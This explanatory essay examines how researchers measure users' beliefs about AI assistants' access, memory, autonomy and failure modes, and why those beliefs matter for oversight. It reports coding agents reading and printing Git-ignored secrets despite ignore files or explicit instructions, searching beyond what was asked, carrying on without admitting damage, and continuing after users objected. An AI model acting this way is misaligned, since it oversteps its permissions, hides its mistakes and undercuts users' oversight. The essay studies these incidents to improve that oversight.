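# Measuring whether users understand what their AI assistants can do

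## What a mental model of an AI assistant is, and what it can be right or wrong about

A user's mental model of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is the set of beliefs they use to explain it, predict it and decide how to use it. These include beliefs about what the assistant can access, what it remembers, what it does without asking and how it goes wrong. Researchers study mental models through elicitation, which is any procedure that gets people to reveal them, and can then compare what users believe with what the assistant does. The comparison matters more now that many assistants are agents, which take actions such as editing files or sending messages as well as answering. Makers of agents often count on user oversight, which means ordinary users noticing, questioning, correcting or stopping what an assistant does, and accurate beliefs may improve it.

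Users can be wrong about which files an AI assistant can read. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in a file named .env. They list that file in another, .gitignore, so that Git, the program that records and shares versions of their code, leaves it out. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a 2027 conference workshop, gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That user may unintentionally send secrets to an outside company. As *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (Martin Paul Eve, 2026) explains, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works on the user's machine, but its language model runs on Anthropic's servers, so whatever the agent reads is sent there.

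Real users have held this belief. In the forum thread *Dot env files are being read by the agent*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was sure they had read that Cursor skipped Git-ignored files, but then saw .env in the list of files the agent had opened. Another poster had believed that the agent saw only the names of the secrets, not their values. For The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026), journalists tested Claude Code with a Git-ignored .env file containing sample secrets. The agent printed the secrets and reminded the user to make sure .env was in .gitignore.

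### Mental models, functional and structural

The idea comes from psychology. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into a theory of reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to that theory. Donald Norman applied the idea to devices the same year in *Some Observations on Mental Models*. He watched people use calculators and concluded that their models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)", as long as they work well enough in use. He also noticed that people mix up similar devices. The .gitignore belief looks like this kind of mistake, because it applies a Git rule to an agent that happens to work in the same folder.

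In Norman's notation, the system is *t*, and its designers and teachers have a conceptual model of it, C(*t*), which they intend to be accurate and complete. The user has a mental model, M(*t*). Researchers can't observe M(*t*) directly, so they reconstruct it from what the user says and does, and this reconstruction is C(M(*t*)). A researcher who scores a user's beliefs is therefore comparing C(M(*t*)) with C(*t*). The answer key is the part of C(*t*) used for scoring, the facts about the system against which the user's beliefs are checked. A low score may mean that the user is wrong, that the questions were clumsy, or that the key was mistaken.

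Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, divide mental models into two kinds. A functional model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, and a structural model is knowledge of how it works inside. For example, anyone who knows that turning up a home thermostat makes the house warmer has a functional model of it. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, found two competing structural models of the thermostat among Michigan residents. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and holds the chosen setting by switching on and off a furnace that runs at a constant rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a car's gas pedal, and a higher setting sends out more heat per minute. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory,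 and thought that it might serve them quite well from day to day. But it wrongly implies that turning the dial far up will warm a cold room faster.

A user of Claude Code can likewise know very well how to ask for a change and get it without knowing that the model runs on somebody else's computer. But structural knowledge also has limits. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) had people play a word-guessing game with an AI partner, and found that those who won more often had better estimates of the partner's abilities. They argue that understanding the underlying technology is not enough to form a good model of such a system, and that its behavior must be studied too. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies by Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), also found mental models outside these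 two kinds, based on analogies and on likeness to humans.

### Four things users hold beliefs about

A user can overestimate or underestimate what an assistant can do. Either mistake can concern the assistant's access, memory, autonomy or failure modes. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) gives designers a similar list of things to convey: what tasks an agent can perform, which parts of the screen it can read and control, what personal data it can see, and what damage it might do, such as spending money or deleting files.

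**Access** means the files, accounts, websites and tools that an assistant can read or change. The programmer who trusts .gitignore underestimates access and leaks secrets as a result. The same list of files can also lead a user to overestimate access. *Ignoring files*, from the software company Docker, explains that the company's agent by default leaves Git-ignored files out of listings and searches, though it will still open one on request. A user who asks that agent whether a password appears anywhere in a folder might take "no" as an answer about the whole folder, when the search may have skipped the files where passwords tend to be.

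**Memory** is what an assistant keeps within a conversation and from one conversation to the next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about features such as ChatGPT's, which extracts notes from a user's conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Some participants thought that memory lasted only for a single chat. People who think so open a new chat to "reset" an assistant that keeps following a bad instruction. If the memory feature is on, the instruction may carry over to the new chat, along with something private that the user mentioned weeks ago.

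Other participants suspected that the company trained the model on their chats, and that strangers might one day extract them from it. This overestimates what the memory feature does, and worried users get less help because they withhold details or avoid the feature. But the worry has some basis, since a provider may train on conversations separately from any memory feature. Eve raises that possibility for the contents of .env files. A fair question about memory has to distinguish the memory feature from training.

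Users can also overestimate how much an assistant remembers within a single conversation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 28 of them, the agent had lost an instruction when its software condensed a long session to fit the model's limited working space. A user who told the agent at the start of a session not to touch a folder may wrongly assume hours later that it still has that instruction.

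**Autonomy** is what an assistant does without asking the user first. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six coding agents and found that hardly any two were alike. The table covers only the rules for the agents' built-in tools for reading and writing files. Separate rules apply to commands that agents run in a terminal.

| Agent | Files inside the project folder | Files outside it |
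|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Acts without asking | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | Acts without asking | Asks |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Acts without asking | Acts without asking |
| VS Code Copilot (Microsoft) | Asks before writing | Refuses |

Someone who switches from Claude Code to Cursor and expects to be asked before each edit underestimates Cursor's autonomy, and may find changes in files they wanted left alone. Someone who switches from Cursor to Claude Code and leaves it to do a long job may return to find it still waiting for permission to write its first file. Agents also go beyond what users request. In one of the 290 reports, a user asked the agent to find a file in the project, and it searched the entire home directory.

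**Failure modes** are the characteristic ways an assistant goes wrong, such as inventing a source. One of them is giving wrong answers about itself. When The Register asked Claude how to keep it from reading a .env file, Claude recommended listing the file in .claudeignore. The journalists did so, and Claude Code read the file anyway. Users who treat an assistant as an authority on how it works overestimate it, and in this case would wrongly believe the file was protected. Users can also overestimate an agent by expecting it to admit damage it has caused. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of harmful cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was reported. The collection draws on public complaints, which are not a random sample of what agents do, so the figure doesn't show how often agents overlook their mistakes in general.

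Underestimates of this kind are harder to notice. A person who once caught a chatbot inventing a source may assume every later reference is invented too, and spend an afternoon redoing a search the chatbot had done correctly. Norman saw the same caution in a calculator user who wrote down partial results because she was afraid of wiping the machine's memory.

An assistant usually fails some of the time, so a belief about failure is usually a belief about how often it happens. Calibration is how closely people's estimates of the chance of success match how often the assistant succeeds. If users expect a correct answer nine times in ten and get one seven times in ten, they overestimate the assistant. Researchers can detect this with a prediction test, in which people forecast what a system will do and researchers score the forecasts against what it then does.

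### Accuracy, trust, reliance and literacy

Surveys often measure trust, reliance, general AI literacy or attitudes and treat the result as a measure of how accurate a user's mental model is. Trust is a willingness to depend on an assistant. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or letting an action go ahead. General AI literacy is knowledge about AI as a field, such as what machine learning is, and an attitude is a feeling for or against AI. A person can score high on any of these and still be wrong about what the assistant on their own computer can open.

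Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give examples of trust, reliance and literacy, which are each different from a mental model, in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. This finding is about trust and doesn't show whether they knew what the permission allowed. About a fifth approved requests by default. This is reliance, and it might be due to a false belief that the requests were harmless, a sound belief that the agent was working in a sealed-off environment, or tiredness. One interviewee was literate enough to know the basic principles of machine learning but still lacked a mental model of what the code editor was doing "under the hood".

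Self-rated understanding is no substitute either. In the same survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood what their agent did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues themselves caution that people usually overrate their own understanding.

The term "mental model" is also confusing because some researchers use it for attitudes. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) applies it to seeing AI as autonomous or as sentient, and examines how people react. That is reasonable to study, but it doesn't require questions with correct answers. Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding separately from confidence and satisfaction, so they could distinguish a satisfied user from one who understood the system. To test understanding, they had 62 participants use a music recommender for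 five days and answer six questions, each describing a goal and offering four actions, one of which served it best.

Writing a correct answer key can be hard. On its help page *Ignore files*, Cursor tells users that it keeps Git-ignored files out of what the AI sees. FrankieSimon (2026) tested a similar statement from the documentation and described the result in *Security Issue*, a post on Cursor's forum. The user listed a file of fake secrets in .gitignore and asked the agent for a small program that needed a key, without mentioning the file. The agent read the file and printed its contents. According to a reply in another thread, *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, the list applied only to indexing, the step in which Cursor catalogues code for search. Staff agreed to make the documentation clearer. A survey that took its answer key from that documentation would have marked correct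 answers wrong.

### Why agents are harder to picture than earlier software

A quarter or more of Americans may have misunderstood even the thermostat, which has one dial and controls one furnace. Sanchez and colleagues point out that today's agents are opaque and adaptive, and act across files, applications and the web.

An agent may also take a different route to the same goal each time. Cursor users can block a file by listing it in .cursorignore, which stops the agent's file-reading tool but not its terminal, where a single command would print the same file. Whether the contents stay private can therefore depend on which tool the agent uses, so a user who tries it once and sees a refusal has learned little about whether the file is protected. Written instructions do not guarantee privacy either. A colleague of Eve's had told Claude in the project's instruction file never to read .env,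 but Claude read it anyway.

A product update can make a user's belief about an assistant wrong, even if the user had checked it and was right at the time. Cursor used to keep .env files from its agent by default, but version 2.5 deliberately removed that default, according to a reply in *Dot env files are being read by the agent*. Whether a belief is correct can also depend on the user's settings. Claude Code refused to open .env once The Register had denied it permission in the proper configuration file, so two people using the same product on the same day can hold opposite beliefs and both be correct.

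Reach is the hardest part for users to see. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) observes that designers often give agents unrestricted access to data and tools, including some that the task does not need. A user therefore cannot tell from the request what the agent can access. Watching the agent helps only up to a point. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who approves an ordinary command to build a program, but one of the program's components is malicious and quietly reads the user's login key. The approval prompt shows the command but not its effects. Some agents also hand parts of a job to other agents that run in parallel. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said of these parallel agents, "honestly, you can't really perceive that".

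## Why oversight by ordinary users is thought to depend on what they believe

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate files from a folder of invoices, and it starts deleting invoices that have no copy. To save them, the user has to look at what the agent is doing, notice the deletions among its other actions, recognise that these files should have stayed, know how to stop the agent, and act before the files are gone. If the user fails at any of these steps, the invoices are lost.

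A false belief can break each step, even for a user who is attentive and means well.

| Step | A false belief that breaks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Access: the agent can change only the folder I opened | The user never checks the other folders |
| Notice | Failure modes: the agent will report anything that goes wrong | The user reads "done" and moves on |
| Recognise | Failure modes: an invented source would look odd | The user accepts a neatly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist |
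| Know how to stop it | Memory: a new chat clears a bad instruction | The assistant follows the same instruction in the new chat |
| Act in time | Autonomy: the agent asks before it sends anything | The user comes back to review an email and finds that it has gone |

One mistaken belief can interfere with several steps of oversight. A programmer who thinks the agent can't access Git-ignored files has no reason to look for .env in the list of files it has opened, and might not see a problem even if they noticed it there.

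Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more general account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, written with high-risk systems in mind. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what comes of it. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when. Beliefs about an assistant belong to epistemic access, which includes knowing what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would achieve. The person doesn't need perfect knowledge, only enough to reduce the risk.

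Accurate beliefs don't help a user meet the other conditions. A well-informed user still lacks causal power if the stop button doesn't work. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may be too bored to keep paying attention, and so lack self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study that builds on the same four conditions, suggests that designers can encourage good intentions by making oversight satisfying.

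Reports of agents going wrong illustrate both the importance and the limits of what users believe. In the incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies, users missed errors in outputs that they went on to use, and errors that the agent carried into its next steps. Some agents finished consequential actions before anyone could react. In 25 of 42 cases, the agent continued or escalated after the user had objected. Those users had already recognised the mistake, so a better understanding of how the agent fails would not have helped them, though some might have benefited from knowing a surer way to stop it, such as closing the program.

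People seem to act on what they believe about failure. Some users in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) stopped an agent before it made a mistake, particularly in tasks that earlier errors had forced them to repeat. But users may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

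### What a check is worth

Checking an AI agent's work takes time, so whether users check it depends partly on how likely they think a mistake is. In a hypothetical example, checking one result takes 5 dollars' worth of a user's time, and a missed error costs 200 dollars. The agent gets 10% of its results wrong, but the user believes it gets only 1% wrong. The user therefore expects to lose an average of 2 dollars per result (1% of 200) by not checking. That is less than the 5 dollars checking would cost, so they skip it. The true expected loss is 20 dollars, so skipping the check leaves them 15 dollars worse off per result on average.

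If the figures are reversed, the agent gets 1% of results wrong and the user believes it gets 10% wrong. The user expects to lose an average of 20 dollars on each unchecked result, so they pay 5 dollars to check each one, which prevents an average loss of only 2 dollars. This wastes 3 dollars per result, or 300 dollars over 100 results. Checking every result also defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes the aim of having a person review and steer an agent as better performance with less effort overall.

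Overestimating the agent costs the user five times as much as underestimating it here, but only because an error costs 200 dollars. If an error cost 60 dollars, overestimating would cost 1 dollar per result and underestimating would cost 4.40 dollars.

In general, a check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of an error, *d* is the chance that a check catches it, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. The example assumed that a check always works, so *d* was 1, and the break-even error rate was 5/200, or 2.5%. A user who believes that the rate is 3% therefore makes the same choice as one who knows that it is 10%. A prediction test would mark the first user down for poor calibration, although their oversight is just as good. The difference between believing 3% and believing 2% is much smaller, yet it decides whether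 the user checks at all.

Beliefs about access, memory and autonomy affect the user's estimate of *L*. Someone may know that the agent errs 10% of the time but think it can only change a draft, and so estimate that an error would cost 20 dollars. They again expect to lose 2 dollars and skip the check. The user's ability to recognise errors matters too. If they would catch only one error in five, a check prevents an average loss of 4 dollars but costs 5, so even a user who knows the true error rate would be right to skip it. People don't do this arithmetic before reading each reply, but it shows why a sensible person with a wrong belief might stop checking.

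### Evidence from system safety and device training

System safety, the study of how accidents arise in complex technology such as aircraft, supports the argument. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found that operators with more complete and accurate mental models are better at monitoring a system, anticipating its failures and intervening before an accident. One of its examples is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understand its operating logic are better able to override it when it behaves unsafely than drivers who only know which buttons to press.

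Rismani and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether these findings apply to everyday AI assistants. An assistant's failures can be subtle and often cause no severe immediate harm, and developers try to make accepting a suggestion as easy as possible. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter also lacks a pilot's long training and the cockpit instruments that warn of trouble.

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, a technical report that preceded their 1984 journal article, Kieras and Bovair (1983) directly tested whether knowing how a device works helps people operate it. They taught 40 people to make a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and lights, using ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half the participants first studied an explanation borrowed from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a starship's weapons.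 Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the weapons. The other half learned by rote, and both groups received identical training in the procedures.

The group with the explanation learned each procedure 28% faster on average than the rote group. In later tests, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair had made some procedures longer than necessary. A week later, the explanation group took an available shortcut 48% of the time, and the rote group did so 16% of the time.

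Understanding helped most with some of the malfunctions. When participants first dealt with a broken accumulator, the rote group took two to three times as long to learn the procedure. In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures themselves. On their first run through the malfunctions, students who had been given the explanation tried an average of 9 actions per problem, compared with 23 for those who hadn't. A user whose agent starts behaving strangely is in a similar position, because nobody has taught them what to do.

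The explanation had drawbacks too. It took 19 minutes to learn and saved only about 13 minutes of training. It also made one type of error more common. Some participants underestimated the device, wrongly concluding that it could not work, and never pressed the firing button. This accounted for 28% of the errors in the group with the explanation and 5% in the rote group. Because a flashing light showed everyone whether they had succeeded, the experiment is better evidence about whether people know what to do than about whether they notice that something is wrong, which is often the harder part with an AI assistant.

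### Objections to relying on informed users

People may need only a functional model. Kieras and Bovair pointed to the telephone, which almost everybody can use but very few people could explain. Their experiment also gives this objection some support. The starship was fictional, so the participants who did better had learned a false account of what was inside the panel. It helped because the parts of the story were connected in the same way as the controls and lights, which let people work out what to press. Kieras concluded in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that the general principles behind a device are not important for working this out.

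Users don't need most of the theory, but they do need the few structural facts that help them foresee trouble, such as that the language model runs on a company's servers and that the software condenses long sessions. They can understand both without knowing what a neural network is. Comparing assistants to telephones also understates the problem, because a caller can usually tell at once when a call has failed.

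A second objection is that product limits may protect people better than understanding does. If an agent cannot open .env, the secrets in that file are safe from the agent even when the user is tired or has never thought about them. People's record as supervisors makes this objection serious. Sterz and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. They also note the irony that developers often build AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, who then end up supervising those systems.

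Still, operators did catch automated errors in some cases, and Sterz and colleagues judge the results mixed overall. They describe one design that makes the human's task easier. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people and systems together made more accurate decisions when the person could choose only from that set. People need little knowledge of how the system works to use a design like this.

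But someone has to set the limits correctly. As The Register's test showed, a user who relies on .claudeignore may have set no limit. Limits also can't cover everything a user wants. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, agents sometimes overlooked a stated requirement, such as that shoes cost less than 100 dollars. A spending cap would prevent that mistake, but the agent could still buy a pair the user finds ugly. Limits are probably the better protection against damage that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as leaked passwords, but users are still needed to catch mistakes that depend on what they had in mind.

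Knowledge may also increase users' confidence more than their care. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how a writing assistant worked understood it better but left more grammatical errors in their letters. This could happen because learning how an assistant works may make it seem more dependable without necessarily teaching users how often it fails. In the checking example, a user whose estimate of the error rate drops from 3% to 2% stops checking. This is a reason to teach people how often an assistant fails and what its failures look like, as well as how it works.

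### Rules and products that assume an informed user

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties, though mainly for organisations and people at work. Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. It first required both to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), softened this duty from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden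 on smaller companies.

Article 4 does not cover private users, because the definition of a deployer in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". A self-employed programmer is a deployer when using Claude Code for a client, but not when using it to sort family photos. Article 4 also does not oblige Anthropic to educate its customers, since they do not operate the system on Anthropic's behalf.

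Article 14 comes closer to the five steps, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

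Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An assistant that drafts emails or edits code would usually belong to neither group, so most of its users will have no right to the understanding that Article 14 requires for overseers.

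For those users, product designs matter more than the law. A permission prompt helps with most of the five steps by showing the user the action, offering a way to refuse it, and pausing the agent until the user decides. But the user still has to recognise whether the action is wrong. To judge a terminal command, for example, they need to know what it can reach. In records of real use, people often approve actions without much thought.

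*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that many products already display the agent's actions and file changes, but argues that this alone does not ensure effective oversight. It recommends organising the interface around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations for how the agent should carry out the task. Users would then oversee changes to the mandate instead of approving each action. They would need to know less about terminal commands, but they would still have to know what they wanted and what could go wrong.

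Many chatbots also display a short warning that they can make mistakes. This may remind people to check, but they still have to judge how often mistakes happen, in which tasks, and what they look like. In the invented example, the user who believed the agent was wrong 1% of the time could agree with such a warning and still skip the check.

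## How researchers elicit users' beliefs and score their accuracy

Two users can agree that a chatbot makes mistakes while one expects an error in every hundred answers and the other in every three. To find out what each believes, a researcher has to get them to explain the belief, draw it, answer questions about it or act on it. Scoring the belief's accuracy then requires facts to compare it with. Sanchez and colleagues divide the methods into four families. The researcher leads in interviews and open-ended questions, while the participant leads in think-aloud and teach-back exercises. In quizzes and prediction tests, participants give structured judgments, and in drawing and card sorting, they produce an object that the researcher can examine. Researchers can also infer beliefs from what people do with a system.

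Each family of methods is based on a different idea of what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. For their review *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy recorded how each of 88 studies defined a mental model, how it elicited one, and what type of model its method was based on. They found that some studies evaluate what people understand about one particular system, while others look for the lay theories people hold about a whole class of systems. Li, Kim and Lou (2026) looked for lay theories in *Into the black box*, where they analysed focus groups in which people tried to explain how AI chatbots work. Such a study can reveal beliefs that no one had thought to ask about, but researchers can't easily mark those beliefs right or wrong. Chatbots differ on points such as memory, so a study of accuracy has to specify a system.

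The review also found that researchers' choice of method depends more on the kind of system and the habits of their research community than on theory, particularly in work on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. So if drivers seem to understand their cars better than chatbot users understand chatbots, the reason may be that researchers questioned the two groups differently. The review offers nine guidelines to help researchers choose methods more deliberately.

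### Interviews, think-aloud and teach-back

In an interview, the participant answers questions such as "What could this agent open on your computer?", and researchers sort the transcribed answers into categories. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, researchers usually study mental models of computer systems in this way or by asking similar questions while people work. Interviews are useful for finding beliefs that the researcher did not expect, such as the suspicion among Zhang and colleagues' participants that strangers could extract their chats from the model. But the questions can easily prompt new beliefs. For example, someone who had never wondered whether an assistant keeps old conversations may form a view on the spot when asked what it remembers from last week. A dozen or two interviews can show that a belief exists, but not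 how common it is.

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they use the system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, compared the main methods and found that think-aloud gives rich information but takes a great deal of transcription and analysis. The method also captures only what people can put into words. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, argue that mental models are often unconscious, and that interviews and surveys in the middle of a task interrupt it. Researchers can avoid the interruption by replaying a recording afterwards and asking participants to explain what they were doing, though by then participants know how things turned out.

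Teach-back asks participants to explain the system as if to somebody else. This exposes gaps that an interviewer could miss if participants simply indicated that they understood. However, explaining something also helps people learn it, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, so teach-back can change the beliefs it measures. A researcher who wants to know whether a tutorial improved users' understanding should therefore have the comparison group do teach-back too.

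Hoffman and colleagues score a user's explanation by breaking an expert's explanation into parts and counting how many of those parts the user also mentions. In their example, the expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations between them, and six complete propositions (such as that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft). An explanation that includes three of the six propositions is 50% complete.

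That percentage ignores any false propositions the user adds. Suppose a programmer gives three correct propositions about Claude Code and then says that it can't open Git-ignored files. The score is still 50%. To catch the mistake, the researcher also has to calculate what share of the programmer's propositions are true, here three out of four. Both measures weight every proposition equally, although believing the false one could lead the programmer to expose a password, and the others may not affect what the programmer does.

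Quicker versions ask participants to criticise an explanation. In the "ShadowBox Lite" task, they list what is good and bad about it, then compare their list with an expert's. In a "glitch detector" task, they look for errors that the researcher has planted in it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may protect an oversimplified picture with "knowledge shields", arguments that explain away whatever contradicts it. For example, a user might see .env in the list of opened files and put it down to a temporary bug.

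### Drawing and card sorting

Drawing works well for eliciting beliefs about where things are and what flows between them. Sanchez and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sunok Lee and Sangsu Lee, *"Hey Alexa, Where Are You?"*, which used drawings to examine how people picture the surroundings of voice assistants. For a coding agent, a participant might draw the laptop, the project folder, the language model and the company's servers, and connect them with arrows. The researcher can turn the arrows into propositions and score them the same way as those from an explanation. A missing arrow is harder to interpret than a wrong one, because the participant may know about the connection but not have drawn it.

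In card sorting, participants group cards labeled with terms such as "saved memory", "chat history" and "training data". The groups show which ideas people consider similar. Someone who puts all three cards in one group may not distinguish the memory feature from training, which would explain some of the worries that Zhang and colleagues heard. But Hoffman and colleagues note that sorting gives little information about events and processes, so the groups don't show what people expect to happen to a message after they send it.

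Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, explain which mistakes each format can detect. A mental model may lack an important element, include one that doesn't belong, or connect the right elements wrongly. A list of elements can reveal only missing or extra ones. If participants also mark which elements go together, researchers can find some wrong connections, but they need arrows to find the rest. For example, a user might know that Claude Code involves files on a laptop and a model on a server, but believe that it downloads the model to the laptop, when it actually sends the files' contents to the model. That user would get full marks on a list or a set of undirected links.

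### Quizzes and prediction tests

A comprehension quiz asks everyone the same questions and marks the replies against an answer key. Quizzes are cheap to run, and their results are easier to compare than those of interviews. In their writing-assistant experiment, Rismani and colleagues showed participants a training video of five to ten minutes, then gave them a five-minute survey of their understanding. A related method asks people to choose the explanation or diagram that best fits what they believe. Kempton's two theories of the thermostat, for example, would work well as a pair of diagrams. With both methods, researchers can find only the misconceptions that the options include, and a well-worded option may suggest an answer the participant would never have thought of.

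People also guess. The usual correction for a multiple-choice test is

corrected score = *R* − *W* / (*C* − 1)

where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options per question. It works because someone who guesses at random among four options gets three wrong for every one right, so each three wrong answers imply one lucky hit. Suppose a person knows 12 answers out of 20 and guesses the other eight. On average they will get two of the eight right, for a raw score of 14 with six wrong, and the correction brings them back to 14 − 6/3 = 12.

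The formula treats each wrong answer as an unlucky guess, but in a test of mental models, many wrong answers are sincere beliefs. Errors from guessing should spread fairly evenly over the three wrong options, so if most errors fall on "it skips files listed in .gitignore", the researcher has found a shared misconception. Knowing this may be more useful than anybody's score. A "don't know" option helps separate ignorance from false belief, which matters because only people with the false belief are likely to act on it.

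Of the methods that ask users for answers, a prediction test comes closest to measuring what they need to know when deciding whether to check an agent's work. Researchers who want to study learning show participants the result after each forecast, while others withhold it. Hoffman and colleagues call the prediction test a quick window into mental models, but they advise researchers to collect a confidence rating and a reason with each forecast, and to have a clear rationale for the cases they choose. If the assistant succeeds on every task in the test, participants can score well by always predicting success, even if they don't know where it fails.

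The reason behind a prediction matters because a correct prediction can rest on a false belief. A programmer may predict that Claude Code won't open .env because Git ignores the file, when in fact a colleague has denied it permission in the configuration. The same prediction will be wrong in a project without that setting. More generally, Schrills and Franke point out that a count of correct predictions doesn't reveal which errors in a user's mental model caused the incorrect ones.

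As a remedy, Schrills and Franke propose asking participants for the AI's rules directly. Participants would see patients' profiles alongside diagnoses from a mock AI whose rules the researchers had written. After a set number of cases, they would build rules from a list, for example that when blood glucose is above a certain level, fatigue makes a diagnosis of diabetes more likely. The researchers could then count the correct elements, the missing elements and the correct relations. They had not yet tried the procedure on participants. Its advantage is that the correct answers are beyond dispute, but nobody uses the mock AI outside the laboratory.

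### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Villareale and Zhu studied people playing *Hey Robot*, a board game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a given word without saying it themselves. They treated each question as evidence of what the player thought would work. To get the word "flying", one player asked how a bird travels. After failures, players began to suspect that the speaker was picking out keywords, and their questions became more like web searches. For "Jurassic Park", one asked what movie Richard Attenborough was in during the '90s. Players who blamed themselves for a failure seemed to learn more about the speaker than those who blamed the speaker.

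This was a preliminary study of a single game session, but it shows that behavioural records can capture beliefs as they change, without interrupting anyone, including beliefs that people couldn't have described. Games also let players test a hunch without risk. Villareale and Zhu suggest that when the stakes are high, people keep to methods they know are safe, which leaves researchers with less to observe.

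Several beliefs can produce the same action, so behaviour alone doesn't show what a user believes. This applies to the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey who approved permission requests by default. Good performance doesn't prove understanding either. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Berry and Broadbent (1984) in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

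Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same person. In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, also cited by Hoffman and colleagues, people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not make better predictions about it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method. To limit the work, a researcher could give the slow elicitation tasks to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants and check whether the results agree with a quicker measure of performance. If they do, researchers can use the quicker measure alone in later studies.

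A good way to study user oversight would be to test whether people can predict an agent's mistakes, and to hold a few interviews to find out why they can't.

### Scoring forecasts

The simplest score for a set of forecasts is the signed bias:

bias = mean predicted success − mean actual success

Bias is positive when users overestimate the assistant and negative when they underestimate it. A user who expects a 90% success rate when the actual rate is 70% has a bias of +20 percentage points. If half the participants overestimate by 20 points and half underestimate by 20, the group's average bias is zero even though every participant is wrong, so researchers should also report the average size of the individual errors, ignoring their direction.

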